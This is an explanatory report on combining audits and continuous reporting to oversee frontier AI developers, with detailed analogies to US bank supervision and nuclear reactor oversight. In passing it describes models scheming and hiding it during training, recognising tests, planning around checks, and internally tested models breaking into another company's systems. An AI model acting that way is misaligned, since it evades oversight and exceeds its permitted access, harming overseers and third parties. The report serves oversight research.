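# Combining on-site audits with continuous reporting to oversee frontier AI developers

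## What on-site audits and continuous reporting each do

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Officials and independent experts can check whether these companies work safely in two main ways. In an on-site audit, outsiders gather evidence themselves from the company's systems, staff and records, usually on its premises. In continuous reporting, the company sends data to an overseer at short fixed intervals, automatically, or whenever a defined event occurs, such as a serious incident.

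Regulators of banks and nuclear power plants use on-site audits and continuous reporting together, and some proposals would do the same for AI. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that the government examine developers and that developers also file disclosures on the automation of their own AI research, every quarter and after any material change. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had earlier listed voluntary disclosure, mandatory reporting, audits and whistleblower protection as complementary ways for a regulator to see into AI development.

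### From training run to release

An overseer would look at different things depending on how a developer works. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, across an enormous body of text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the developer sets the model tasks in training environments, such as coding problems with a program that grades the answers, and adjusts it toward whatever earned a high score. The developer periodically saves copies of the model, known as checkpoints, during training. Training also produces transcripts, which record the instructions a model received, the text it wrote and the actions it took.

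The developer tests some of these checkpoints for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking, and for bad tendencies, such as deceiving users. Its staff then start using the model internally for testing, research and engineering. Models write code, run experiments, and help train and monitor other models. Much of this work is done by agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. Some models may only ever be used internally. The developer releases others to the public through a product or an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model and receive answers.

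| Step | Records it leaves | What outsiders normally see |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Checkpoints, training data and environments, transcripts of practice attempts | Little or nothing while the run is under way |
| Evaluation | Scores, transcripts, internal risk assessments | Results the developer publishes, and whatever outside testers measure through an API |
| Internal use | Transcripts of agents at work, permission settings, monitoring alerts, incident logs | General statements in public documents; summaries for some regulators |
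| Release | The final checkpoint, usage logs | The model itself, and the developer's published account of it |

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators have mostly tested checkpoints through an API, sometimes with a pre-release version or one without the usual safety refusals. This access is enough to answer many questions about what a finished model can do. It is much less useful for finding out how the company trained the model or what the company's own agents are doing with it. Those questions became more urgent after OpenAI models being tested internally broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

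Testing only the finished model can also give a false picture of how it developed. Scheming, where a model appears to follow instructions while covertly pursuing another goal, may increase during training and then become hidden because the model no longer spells out its reasoning or has learned to phrase it innocently. Charnock and colleagues draw this possibility from work by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for such behaviour. They also cite a measurement on OpenAI's o3, in which the rate at which the model remarked that it might be under test rose from 2% to over 20% during one stretch of reinforcement learning. The o3 figures show a tendency changing substantially within a single run, but they do not show one disappearing. A tester with only the final checkpoint could not tell which of these had happened.

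The public learns very little about how developers use their own AI systems internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) collects some of what developers had volunteered. OpenAI had disclosed that its researchers used its coding agent Codex to monitor and debug a training run, and Anthropic that its staff used its Mythos model widely in the later stages of that model's development. Such statements show little more than that internal use happens. California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both call for some reporting on internal use, but neither specifies which facts a developer must give.

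### What auditors find and what they miss

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) treats an audit as a methodical examination, by someone qualified, of what an organisation does, keeps, builds and claims, carried out so that others can rely on the result. For AI, it also requires deep and secure access to non-public information. The great advantage of working on site is that auditors can change what they examine as they learn more. An auditor puzzled by a log can find the engineer who wrote the logging code, ask what the log omits, and then request the missing information, which a form designed six months earlier would not have asked for.

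Audits go out of date, though, because developers keep modifying their models and the software around them, and users find new uses for both. Brundage and colleagues write that a conclusion that was accurate at the time of the audit may mislead in some respects "within days or weeks".

Auditors also see only a sample of a company's systems. The same paper grades audits on four levels of assurance, and the lower two depend on trust. A first-level audit typically takes a few weeks, and auditors accept most of the company's statements at face value. They can catch a glaring mismatch between a policy and the paperwork, but they will probably miss one between the paperwork and daily practice. A second-level audit takes months and draws mainly on direct evidence. Auditors can still overlook problems in any system they did not sample, and they have to assume that the sample is representative and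 that nobody at the company is actively deceiving them. The two higher levels, meant to exclude most or all deception, were not yet feasible when the paper appeared in January 2026.

More frequent audits would keep the findings more current, but they are expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a first-level audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level audit $1 million or more, though they consider both figures very uncertain. Even at half those prices, nobody would commission a new audit each time a developer changed an agent's permissions.

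### What a stream of reports leaves out

Continuous reporting costs far less per observation than on-site audits and supplies new data regularly, but it covers only what the firm chose or was asked to measure. Suppose a developer reports every week what share of its agents' transcripts its monitoring software has scanned. If some agents run outside the system that counts transcripts, their transcripts are neither scanned nor included in the total. The reported share can then stay high without anyone at the company lying, and nothing in the data would prompt an overseer to look further.

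Even when data arrive faster, standardised reports have no field for the odd or unexpected facts that a supervisor picks up in conversation. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that polices US securities dealers, runs software over automated reports of every transaction in the securities markets. Bennett, who uses this example in an essay on supervising AI companies, points out that such monitoring is feasible only because the records share a highly standardised form.

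In principle, the two methods complement each other, because reports can reveal what has changed since the last audit and auditors can check whether the reported numbers are accurate. Brundage and colleagues suggest dividing the work by how fast things change. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so a deep assessment once or twice a year may be enough. A training run, a release or a serious incident would each trigger its own review. Automated monitoring would cover what changes daily, such as a model's behaviour through its API or the configuration of the software around it. Brundage and colleagues also want every audit conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. Automatic lapsing requires a steady flow of data, because otherwise no one outside the company would learn that a condition had failed.

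Combining audits with continuous reporting does not necessarily fix the weaknesses of each. If auditors work from the same logs that generate the reports, a fault in the logs affects both, so agreement between them does not show that either is accurate. To fix these weaknesses, auditors need access to evidence that the reporting system did not produce, and reports must arrive early enough and in enough detail for auditors to know where to look.

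### Wills on supervision

Somebody also has to decide what to ask for next and what to do about the answer. Peter Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a summary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, that public servants engaged in supervision should make these decisions. By supervision he means strong powers to gather information, combined with discretion over how to act on it. The approach comes from banking, where supervisors can read internal documents and risk assessments, interview employees at any level, look at new products before they go on sale, and require changes when something worries them.

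A supervisor's access to information and its discretion to act depend on each other. An official who can demand more than the standard report has to use judgement in choosing what to demand, and an official who can act but knows only what the firm volunteers will act badly. Wills thinks discretion also improves the flow of information, because a company that is forthcoming can expect lighter treatment. Discretion also lets a supervisor respond in proportion, starting with informal advice and moving on to delaying a launch, without waiting for a legislature to write a new rule.

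One proposal for AI would start with a law that forbids certain activities, such as training a model above some threshold of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Developers would first send regular reports on their activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could then ask for more information about anything that concerned them, sit in on internal meetings and review documentation on what the models can do. Early on, supervisors might do little more than pass good practices from one developer to another. If they later found serious risks, they could delay a release, require modifications or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. These powers would also cover internal use, since they do not depend on a public launch.

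Wills acknowledges that supervision has drawbacks. Wide discretion is in tension with the rule of law and can produce arbitrary decisions. Companies may not know how to comply, and over-eager officials may block useful work. Supervisors hold confidential material, which gives hackers another target. Overseers may also drift toward the interests or outlook of the firms they oversee, a problem known as capture, which Wills considers a particular danger where industry pays far more than government. In his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he therefore argues that governments should use supervision only where no other form of regulation can reach the goal, where the goal matters more than the risks of granting officials such discretion, and where supervision could succeed.

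He concludes that frontier AI passes the test, but the last part, whether supervision could succeed, looks the least secure. It depends on whether governments can hire people who can interpret what they receive, and on whether the available information is much use for judging the danger.

### Bennett on layers

Michael Bennett builds on Wills and asks how information should reach supervisors. He regards stationing inspectors inside the company as an operational detail. It makes sense at a nuclear plant, where the processes are physical, but is mostly unnecessary in finance. He expects AI to resemble finance, except when supervisors need to examine a model's internals, which they should probably do at the developer's offices for security. He thinks it matters more that a team stays with one company long enough to understand it and never goes long without new information.

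Supervisors would carry out light, continuous monitoring through frequent reports on key variables, data that software can check, and routine conversations with staff from the board downward. They would also periodically review particular topics in depth. They would normally begin by asking whether the company manages its risks competently, and would examine the underlying data when a question was important enough or a summary looked inadequate or misleading. In AI, that might mean trying to reproduce a surprising safety test result.

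This way of regulating is expensive, and Bennett names five conditions that justify it. The first is gaming. The more predictable the reporting, the more easily a firm can satisfy the form and ignore the purpose, and the best defence is the freedom to demand anything. The second is complexity, since a firm that is hard to understand needs people who study it full time. The third is speed, because safety can deteriorate between scheduled inspections. Bennett notes that AI safety testing clusters around product launches, while he expects the gravest future risks to come from internal use of models in AI research. The fourth is that the stakes are high enough to justify the expense, and the fifth is that the firms are few enough to make it affordable. He counts 54 nuclear plants in the United States, eight bank holding companies under the fullest federal supervision, and between three and six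 companies at the AI frontier.

The claim about the number of firms is the easiest of these to accept, though that number could grow as older capabilities become cheap to reproduce. Brundage and colleagues independently support the claim about speed, since they say that audit conclusions soon go out of date. Bennett is less sure about gaming, and says he does not know which features of an industry make it worse. He also warns that his method could mislead, because finance and nuclear power may have this kind of oversight for historical and political reasons. If so, its existence there would show little about what AI needs.

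Bennett raises a difficulty that affects whether the layers can correct each other. Even a large supervisory team cannot read everything, so it relies on material that the firm has already sorted and summarised, and a deep review can inherit some of the reports' blind spots. He replies that a firm that seems to be hiding something invites a more intrusive and expensive investigation, and that evasion would defeat any other kind of regulation sooner. Both points are fair, but the first requires supervisors to become suspicious, which a well-curated summary would prevent.

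His most important caveat is that AI has no agreed measure of safety comparable to those used in banking and nuclear power. Bank supervisors have value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should not exceed at a given level of probability. Nuclear regulators have core damage frequency, the expected rate of accidents that damage a reactor's core. Bennett takes the lack of such a measure as a further reason to prefer flexible supervision to fixed rules. That seems right for the deep reviews, but the lack is more of a problem for the light layer, because a weekly figure is useful to an overseer only if people broadly agree on what a rise in it means.

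*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who should be able to halt frontier AI work, raises a broader doubt about borrowing oversight mechanisms from other industries. Those industries developed the mechanisms it surveys for risks that moved more slowly, stayed within one country, could be described in advance and were mostly reversible. It also says that the AI system under examination may be able to read the check and plan around it, which a bank's loan portfolio cannot do. A reassuring indicator may therefore mean either that the developer has its models under control or that a model has learned to recognise the test.

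## How bank supervisors use quarterly data and examinations together

Every US bank files a standard set of accounts each quarter, known as the Call Report, with its regulators. Examiners also visit each bank every 12 to 18 months. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) examines national banks. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) share the work of examining state-chartered banks with state regulators. These agencies have kept the filings, the examiners' ratings and the dates of bank failures for decades, so economists can measure how much supervisors learn from the filings and how much from the visits.

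### From quarterly accounts to a warning

An examination ends with a CAMELS rating, which runs from 1 for the soundest banks to 5 for the most unsafe. The letters stand for the six things examiners assess: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. (Older studies write CAMEL, because examiners began to rate market risk only in the late 1990s.) A bank rated 3 or worse gets more frequent examinations, pays more for deposit insurance and may face limits on its activities. Between examinations, supervisors therefore most want to find banks that were rated 1 or 2 last time but would be rated 3 or worse today.

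The FDIC built a statistical system called SCOR to find them. *The SCOR System of Off-Site Monitoring* (Collier, Forbush and colleagues, 2003) describes how it works. SCOR takes 12 figures from the Call Report and expresses each as a percentage of the bank's assets. Five of them track loans that have gone bad or are going bad, and two track the money the bank has set aside for losses. The others are equity, pre-tax income, liquid assets, volatile funding, and the total of loans and long-term securities. Every quarter the FDIC estimates how the ratings examiners gave over the past year relate to the figures the same banks had filed a year earlier, then applies that relationship to the newest filings. SCOR therefore forecasts what examiners would conclude, and its accuracy depends on the accuracy of their ratings.

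The Federal Reserve has a similar system, SEER, which consists of two models. As *Could a CAMELS downgrade model improve off-site surveillance?* explains, one model estimates the probability that a bank will fail within two years, and the other produces a "shadow" CAMELS rating from the latest accounts. Hirtle and Lopez (1999), in *Supervisory Information and the Frequency of Bank Examinations*, used a version of the rating model that takes the form of an ordered logit. It first adds up the bank's ratios, each multiplied by an estimated weight, to get a score *S*, where a higher score means a weaker bank. It then converts the score into probabilities:

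P(rating is *k* or better) = 1 / (1 + exp(*S* − *c*ₖ)), for *k* = 1, 2, 3, 4

The model also estimates the four cut-off points *c*ₖ that separate neighbouring ratings. For a bank now rated 1 or 2, the chance of a serious downgrade is one minus the probability of a rating of 2 or better.

Collier and colleagues work through a hypothetical bank. SCOR gives it a 3.2% chance of a 1 at the next examination, 55.0% of a 2, 36.5% of a 3, 4.9% of a 4 and 0.4% of a 5. Its chance of a downgrade to 3 or worse is the sum of the last three figures, or 41.8%. The system also shows which ratios account for the gap between this bank and a typical bank with a rating of 2:

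| Item, as a share of total assets | Typical bank rated 2 | Example bank | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-tax income | 1.38% | 0.10% | 29% |
| Loans no longer accruing interest | 0.23% | 1.51% | 28% |
| Loans 30–89 days late | 0.75% | 2.23% | 19% |
| Loans at least 90 days late | 0.10% | 0.89% | 10% |
| Equity | 9.31% | 13.59% | −7% |

The bank has plenty of capital, which counts in its favour, but it earns almost nothing and many of its borrowers have stopped paying.

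When a bank's downgrade probability is 35% or more, the FDIC case manager assigned to it must review everything the agency knows about the bank. The case manager can then leave the bank alone, watch it more closely or schedule an examination. The FDIC chose 35% largely to fit the staff time available. It started with 30% in 1999 and raised the threshold after a weakening economy in 2001 produced more reviews than its staff could handle. An overseer that sets thresholds to fit its staff time becomes less sensitive to warning signs just as more firms get into trouble.

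Collier and colleagues tested SCOR on past data and found that its accuracy varied a great deal with the economy. They looked at examinations held four to six months after a given Call Report. In the 1990 data, 894 of these examinations ended in a downgrade to 3 or worse. SCOR would have flagged 988 banks, of which 490 were downgraded. In the 1998 data, examiners downgraded 232 banks, and SCOR would have flagged 82, of which 26 were downgraded. From 1993 on, SCOR flagged only about 16% of downgrades in advance, and about 27% of its warnings proved correct, which was still roughly nine times better than random guessing.

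Collier and colleagues attribute the poor results to the kind of problem that examiners find in good times. A bank may loosen its lending standards or let its internal controls weaken long before any borrower misses a payment, and its accounts look healthy until then. SCOR does even worse when the accounts are false. It gave excellent ratings to BestBank and the First National Bank of Keystone, which both later failed. Both had badly misstated their condition, and examiners uncovered the fraud.

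SCOR's approach would be hard to apply to AI because it needed thousands of past ratings on one scale before it could turn a filing into a probability. A supervisor of a handful of AI developers would have no such record. It could still set thresholds for reported numbers, but it would have to choose them by judgement and would not know how often they would miss a problem.

### On site, and after the visit

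Suppose the case manager sends examiners to the example bank. Supervisors use off-site analysis to bring an examination forward, choose which parts of a bank to concentrate on and assign their most experienced people. Here the examiners would probably start with the late loans. On site they can inspect individual loans and judge how likely each borrower is to repay, which they cannot learn from the Call Report. They can also assess the bank's controls and management directly.

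Rezende and Wu (2013), in *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance*, describe the usual steps of a bank examination. Examiners ask the staff for information and explanations, then take their preliminary conclusions to senior management and, where appropriate, the board. They write a report on each of the six CAMELS areas. The agency rates each area and the bank as a whole, and these ratings are not made public. Its senior staff meet the bank's leaders to deliver a letter that explains the ratings and what the bank must fix.

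The letter may contain findings, which are weaknesses the bank has to correct. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) describes how the Federal Reserve follows up on them. Its most common findings are "matters requiring attention" and the more urgent "matters requiring immediate attention". The bank normally writes a plan with a timetable, and supervisors approve it and track progress. If the bank is too slow, supervisors can replace the confidential finding with a public enforcement action, fine the bank, or restrict its growth, dividends and acquisitions.

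Examinations also change the quarterly data. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) used confidential records of all US commercial bank examinations from 2000 to 2023 and found that banks became much more likely to revise an earlier Call Report immediately after an examination. These revisions explain up to half of the fall in failing banks' capital over their last five years. Banks with bad loans have an incentive to delay reporting the losses, and examiners force them to do so. As Correia and colleagues point out, the accounts are therefore partly a product of supervision rather than independent evidence.

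This makes it harder to judge how well the off-site models work on their own. Collier and colleagues tested SCOR on Call Reports filed several months before an examination, because banks almost always revise the one filed just before. They also removed dividends from the model. Supervisors often restrict dividends at banks they already consider troubled, so low dividends partly reflected supervisors' earlier actions. Any overseer that trains a warning system on its own past decisions will have the same problem.

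### How long an examination stays useful

Cole and Gunther (1995), in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, tested how quickly examination ratings become outdated. They estimated a model with seven Call Report ratios on bank failures between 1986 and early 1988. They then used figures from the end of 1987 to rank 9,880 banks by their risk of failing between April 1988 and March 1990, a period in which 244 of them failed. They also ranked the same banks by their latest examination ratings and counted how many of the failures fell in the worst tenth of each list.

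| Age of the ratings included | Banks | Failures in the worst tenth by rating | Failures in the worst tenth by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest quarter only | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| Up to two quarters | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Up to three quarters | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| Up to four quarters | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| All ages | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |
| Only those based on 1986 data or earlier | 2,008 | 59% | 95% |

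A new CAMEL rating predicted bank failure about as well as the model did. When the sample included ratings three quarters old, the model did better, and it did far better for banks whose ratings rested on data at least a year old. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the examiners, because CAMEL ratings summarise a bank's condition and were never meant to forecast failure. It also favours the model, because recent examinations had already corrected some of its data. Cole and Gunther concluded that off-site models should complement examinations, which are the only way to ensure that the accounts are accurate.

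Hirtle and Lopez reached an apparently opposite result, finding that a bank's previous rating helped predict its next one for six to twelve quarters. They studied ratings from 1989 to 1995 and predicted each bank's next rating in two ways, once from Call Report data and related facts, and once with the previous rating added. If adding the old rating improved the forecast, it must have contained information that the accounts lacked. For banks already rated 3, 4 or 5, the old rating stopped helping after three to six quarters, and it lost its value faster in years when the whole industry was under stress. In the 1990 data, adding a rating no more than six quarters old raised the share of correct predictions from about 67% to about 75%. When the previous rating was older, only about 40% of predictions were correct, with or without it.

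These results are compatible because the two studies asked different questions. Cole and Gunther found that a supervisor who had only an old rating would do better with new accounts once the rating was about six months old. Hirtle and Lopez found that, at most banks, the old rating was still worth consulting alongside new accounts for at least a year and a half. Examiners' findings about management and controls keep some value well after their overall rating has become unreliable. Hirtle and Lopez also stress that six to twelve quarters is an upper bound, since no useful information remains by then, so examiners should return sooner. They considered the annual examinations that Congress had required since 1991 reasonable.

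A more recent comparison suggests that ratings are better at detecting trouble than at predicting it. In a later presentation of their study, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) scored each predictor on how well it separated failed banks from survivors, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For failures within a year, CAMELS ratings scored 0.96 and a model based on solvency, funding and loan growth scored 0.94. For failures four to five years ahead, tested on data not used to fit the models, ratings scored 0.66 and the financial model 0.78. Fast loan growth was the most useful early sign, but it usually looks like success at the time, which may be why examiners did not mark banks down for it.

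### Dedicated teams at the largest banks

Using quarterly filings to flag banks for a visit suits a country with thousands of small banks, where supervisors must decide which few need attention. Supervisors already have staff at the largest banks, so they do not need a model to decide where to send them. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff working full time on each of the eight largest and most important bank holding companies. The OCC goes further and stations examiners permanently in the offices of large national banks, whereas British regulators tend to supervise from outside.

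*Supervising large, complex financial institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes the daily work of these supervisory teams but doesn't assess how effective it is. The teams spend most of their time reading the bank's daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly internal reports on its business lines, risk management and controls. In regular meetings at the bank, they may ask an executive, "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" Each year they plan which topics to examine in depth and assess how the previous year's supervision went.

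A Call Report contains the same items for every bank, so supervisors can compare thousands of banks and estimate a model from the data. Internal reports vary from bank to bank because each bank's managers use their own to run it. These reports show much more about how a bank makes decisions, but a supervisor needs months or years of familiarity to notice what is missing from them. Working so closely with the same people also increases the risk of regulatory capture.

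Until the early 1990s, supervisors mostly judged a bank once a year by the quality of its existing loans and other assets. Hirtle and colleagues describe a shift since then toward asking whether the bank manages its risks well enough to cope with future trouble. At the largest banks, supervisors now discuss risk models and governance as much as loans. This approach is closer to what Wills and Bennett propose for AI, and it relies more on judgement that outsiders cannot easily check.

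### Whether more supervision makes banks safer

US agencies and banks spend a great deal on supervision. Correia and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the OCC had more than 3,000 full-time examiners and the Federal Reserve more than 2,300. Critics complain that supervisors miss crises or act too late, and Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has argued that they restrict lending. Since early 2025, there has also been public discussion of merging some of the agencies.

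Researchers struggle to measure whether closer supervision works, because supervisors spend the most time on the banks that worry them. A simple comparison would show that heavily supervised banks are riskier, which could be misread as evidence that supervision causes risk. Researchers have therefore had to look for banks that received more attention for reasons unrelated to their condition.

Rezende and Wu found such a reason in the law, which lets sound banks below a certain size go 18 months between examinations but requires slightly larger ones to have one every 12 months. Congress and regulators raised the size limit from $100 million in assets to $250 million and then $500 million, so they could check that the effect moved with the limit. In data from 1994 to 2012, shortening the interval by 100 days reduced non-performing loans by 0.64 percentage points, compared with an average of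 about 1% of all loans. It also reduced loan losses and raised the return on equity by 1.68 percentage points, compared with an average of about 12%. More frequent examinations seem to have led banks to take fewer bad risks.

The effect on non-performing loans is surprisingly large, and the study covers only small banks near the size limits. Emmons (2012) made both points about an earlier draft in his *Discussion of "The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance"*, and he thought the draft offered no evidence that would apply to large US banks.

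Hirtle and colleagues studied larger banks. The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts, and its staff spend more hours on the biggest banks in each district than their size alone would justify. A bank that ranks near the top in one district may be no larger than a middling bank in another. Hirtle and colleagues matched pairs of such banks on size, complexity, lending and other traits. The banks that ranked near the top of their district had non-performing loan ratios 15–25% lower than their matches, and their earnings were less volatile. A 20% increase in supervisory hours was associated with a 9–10% fall in earnings volatility. The closely watched banks did not grow more slowly or earn less.

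The district comparison could still mislead if the top banks in a district have some advantage that the matching missed, such as weaker local competition, and Hirtle and colleagues say they cannot rule this out. They also cannot tell which supervisory activity lowers risk, or how best to divide time among activities, because they measure only total hours, which combine reading reports, meetings and formal examinations. In a follow-up, *How Does Supervision Affect Bank Performance during Downturns?*, Byambaa, Hirtle and colleagues (2020) report that the benefits emerge when the industry is in trouble, so an evaluation done during good years would probably underrate supervision.

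Concentrating on the biggest firms also has a drawback. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021) modelled how the Federal Reserve allocates its supervisors' hours and found that supervision significantly affected bank risk. After 2008 the Federal Reserve moved staff toward the largest banks, and they estimate that this raised average risk across all banks. The move may still have been right, since the collapse of a very large bank does far more damage than that of a smaller one.

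The clearest evidence on strictness comes from the financial crisis of 2008. At some banks, federal and state examiners take turns leading the examination, and federal examiners tend to give lower ratings to banks in the same condition. Which of them led the examination early in the crisis was close to random. Correia and colleagues found that banks with the stricter examiners recognised more losses and paid out less in dividends. These banks were also 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, a large effect given the average failure rate of 3.4%. Stricter supervision had mostly exposed and closed banks that a lenient examiner would have let continue. Among the banks that failed, those under stricter supervision closed about a year sooner, which saved the deposit insurance fund about 9% of the bank's assets, when an average failure cost it about 23%. Lending between 2008 and 2013 also grew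 by about 6 percentage points less at the more strictly supervised banks.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors usually expect a bank's failure and choose when to close it. More than 80% of the banks that failed between 2000 and 2023 had already faced public enforcement action. The authorities nearly always closed them on a Friday, usually after arranging for another bank to take over the deposits. Correia and colleagues name Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, as an exception. Its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed it the next morning.

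The Federal Reserve's own review, published in April 2023 by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, shows that supervisors knew about many of the bank's weaknesses before it failed. The bank had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and much of its money was in long-term securities that lost value as interest rates rose. Examiners noticed shortcomings in how it handled interest-rate risk as early as 2020 but made no formal finding on them until November 2022. In November 2021 they recorded serious problems with its planning for withdrawals, and in May 2022 they did the same for its board and risk management. When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings, about three times as many as its peers.

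According to the review, supervisors did not fully grasp how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and they did not make it fix known problems quickly enough. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. Supervisors began drafting an enforcement agreement in 2022 but had not finished it when the bank collapsed. More frequent data would have helped little, because the examiners had already written down much of what was wrong. They needed a deadline for correcting findings, a penalty for missing it, and senior officials willing to impose that penalty on a bank that still looked profitable.

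## How nuclear inspectors combine a permanent presence with reported indicators

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps at least two inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant in the United States, and each plant sends the agency performance figures every quarter. Since April 2000 the NRC has combined inspections and these figures in its Reactor Oversight Process. Under the previous system, it rated each reactor only about once every two years, according to *Reactor Oversight Process*, an account by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group. Critics also found the old ratings inconsistent and subjective. The NRC now publishes in advance what it will do at each level of performance, whereas bank supervisors have wide discretion over how to respond to a bad rating.

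### Resident inspectors and quarterly indicators

Charnock and colleagues cite US nuclear inspection as a precedent for placing independent evaluators inside AI developers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors, known as residents, at plants, where they have the same immediate access as regular employees. Residents walk through the plant, watch operators in the control room and read the log in which staff record faults. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit to inspect areas such as engineering and radiation protection. The NRC moves residents to another site after at most seven years to limit the risk that they start to favor the company they inspect.

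Every plant receives a baseline programme of inspections, whatever its record. These inspections took 2,012 hours a year at a typical site with two reactors, according to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). The programme covers seven areas of safety, which the NRC calls cornerstones. Four concern the reactor: preventing disruptive events, keeping safety systems ready, maintaining the barriers that contain radioactive material, and preparing for emergencies. The other three cover workers' exposure to radiation, releases that could harm the public, and security.

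Plants report indicators for these areas about 21 days after each quarter ends. The NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025) explains that the baseline inspections are meant to cover whatever the indicators miss or measure only in part. One indicator tracks how often a reactor shuts down unexpectedly, adjusted for how long it ran:

shutdown rate = 7,000 × unplanned shutdowns in the past four quarters / hours the reactor ran in those quarters

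A reactor that runs 80% of the time operates for about 7,000 hours a year, so the number of unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 operating hours is roughly the number in a normal year.

### From a colour to a response

The NRC gives each indicator one of four colours, and it grades inspectors' findings on the same scale. For most faults in reactor equipment, it estimates how much the fault added to the risk of core damage:

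added risk = increase in yearly core damage frequency while the fault lasted × days it lasted / 365

| Colour | Significance of a finding | Added risk of core damage | Shutdown rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Up to 3 |
| White | Low to moderate | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Above 3 |
| Yellow | Substantial | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Above 6 |
| Red | High | Above 1 in 10,000 | Above 25 |

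The NRC grades findings on security or emergency planning by other methods, because it cannot calculate a core damage risk for them. All the colours then go into a table called the Action Matrix, which sets the agency's response. The main rules since early 2026 are:

| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results | Carries out the baseline inspections |
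| 2 | White results | Also checks the plant's own analysis of the causes |
| 3 | One Yellow result | Investigates independently how far the problem extends |
| 4 | Several Yellow results or one Red | Inspects the plant broadly, including its safety culture, and considers a shutdown |
| 5 | The NRC has lost confidence that the plant can operate safely | Orders a shutdown |

Suppose a reactor runs for 8,000 hours in a year and has four unplanned shutdowns. Its rate is 3.5 per 7,000 hours, which is White. The plant reports the figure in late April for the quarter that ended in March, and the NRC places the plant in Column 2, effective 1 January. In May a resident inspector discovers that an emergency diesel generator had been unable to start for 30 days. If the fault raised the core damage frequency by 3 in 10,000 a year while it lasted, the added risk was 0.0003 × 30/365, or about 1 in 40,000.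 That makes the finding Yellow and puts the plant in Column 3.

The NRC may not settle the grade until August, but the finding counts from 1 April, the start of the quarter in which inspectors first raised it with the plant. The plant stays in Column 3 until it passes the wider inspection, even if its shutdown rate returns to Green sooner. If it passes in November and has no other open problems, it returns to Column 1. These steps follow the October 2024 edition of the NRC's Action Matrix manual, *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*. Officials can depart from the matrix only if the agency's executive director approves and informs the commissioners. Under a similar rule, a supervisor who hesitated to act against a profitable firm, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank, would at least have to explain the delay.

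Until 2026, a plant with three simultaneous White results in the reactor cornerstones also moved to Column 3. The commissioners ended this rule in January in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), so a plant with several White results now stays in Column 2. They also decided that a White finding would no longer count in the matrix if the plant had discovered the problem itself, though inspectors still check the repair. NRC staff had argued that exempting these findings would encourage plants to look for faults, and that no plant had reached Column 3 through accumulated White results since 2015. Both arguments are reasonable, but several moderate faults can share a cause, such as poor maintenance, and the matrix no longer requires a wider inspection to look for it.

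### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found a cavity, roughly 7 inches by 5, in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had been leaking for years through a crack in one of the tubes that pass through the lid, and the acid had eaten through more than 6 inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held in the water, at a pressure of more than 2,000 pounds per square inch, which the lining was not designed to bear.

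The plant's indicators had stayed Green while the lid corroded. One of them measured coolant leaks, but only those whose source the operators had identified. Leakage from unknown sources had risen to around 0.2 gallons a minute, still well below the licence limit of 1 gallon. The indicator therefore missed the leak that was corroding the lid, even if the plant reported every figure correctly.

There were other signs on site. Rust and boric acid kept clogging the filters of the radiation monitors, and the air coolers needed repeated cleaning. During refuelling in 2000, staff photographed rust-coloured deposits running down from the lid. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the resident inspectors had known about several of these signs but not recognised what they meant. It also found that the NRC had inspected the plant less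 and asked fewer questions because it regarded the owner, FirstEnergy, as a good performer. More scrutiny might have corrected that view.

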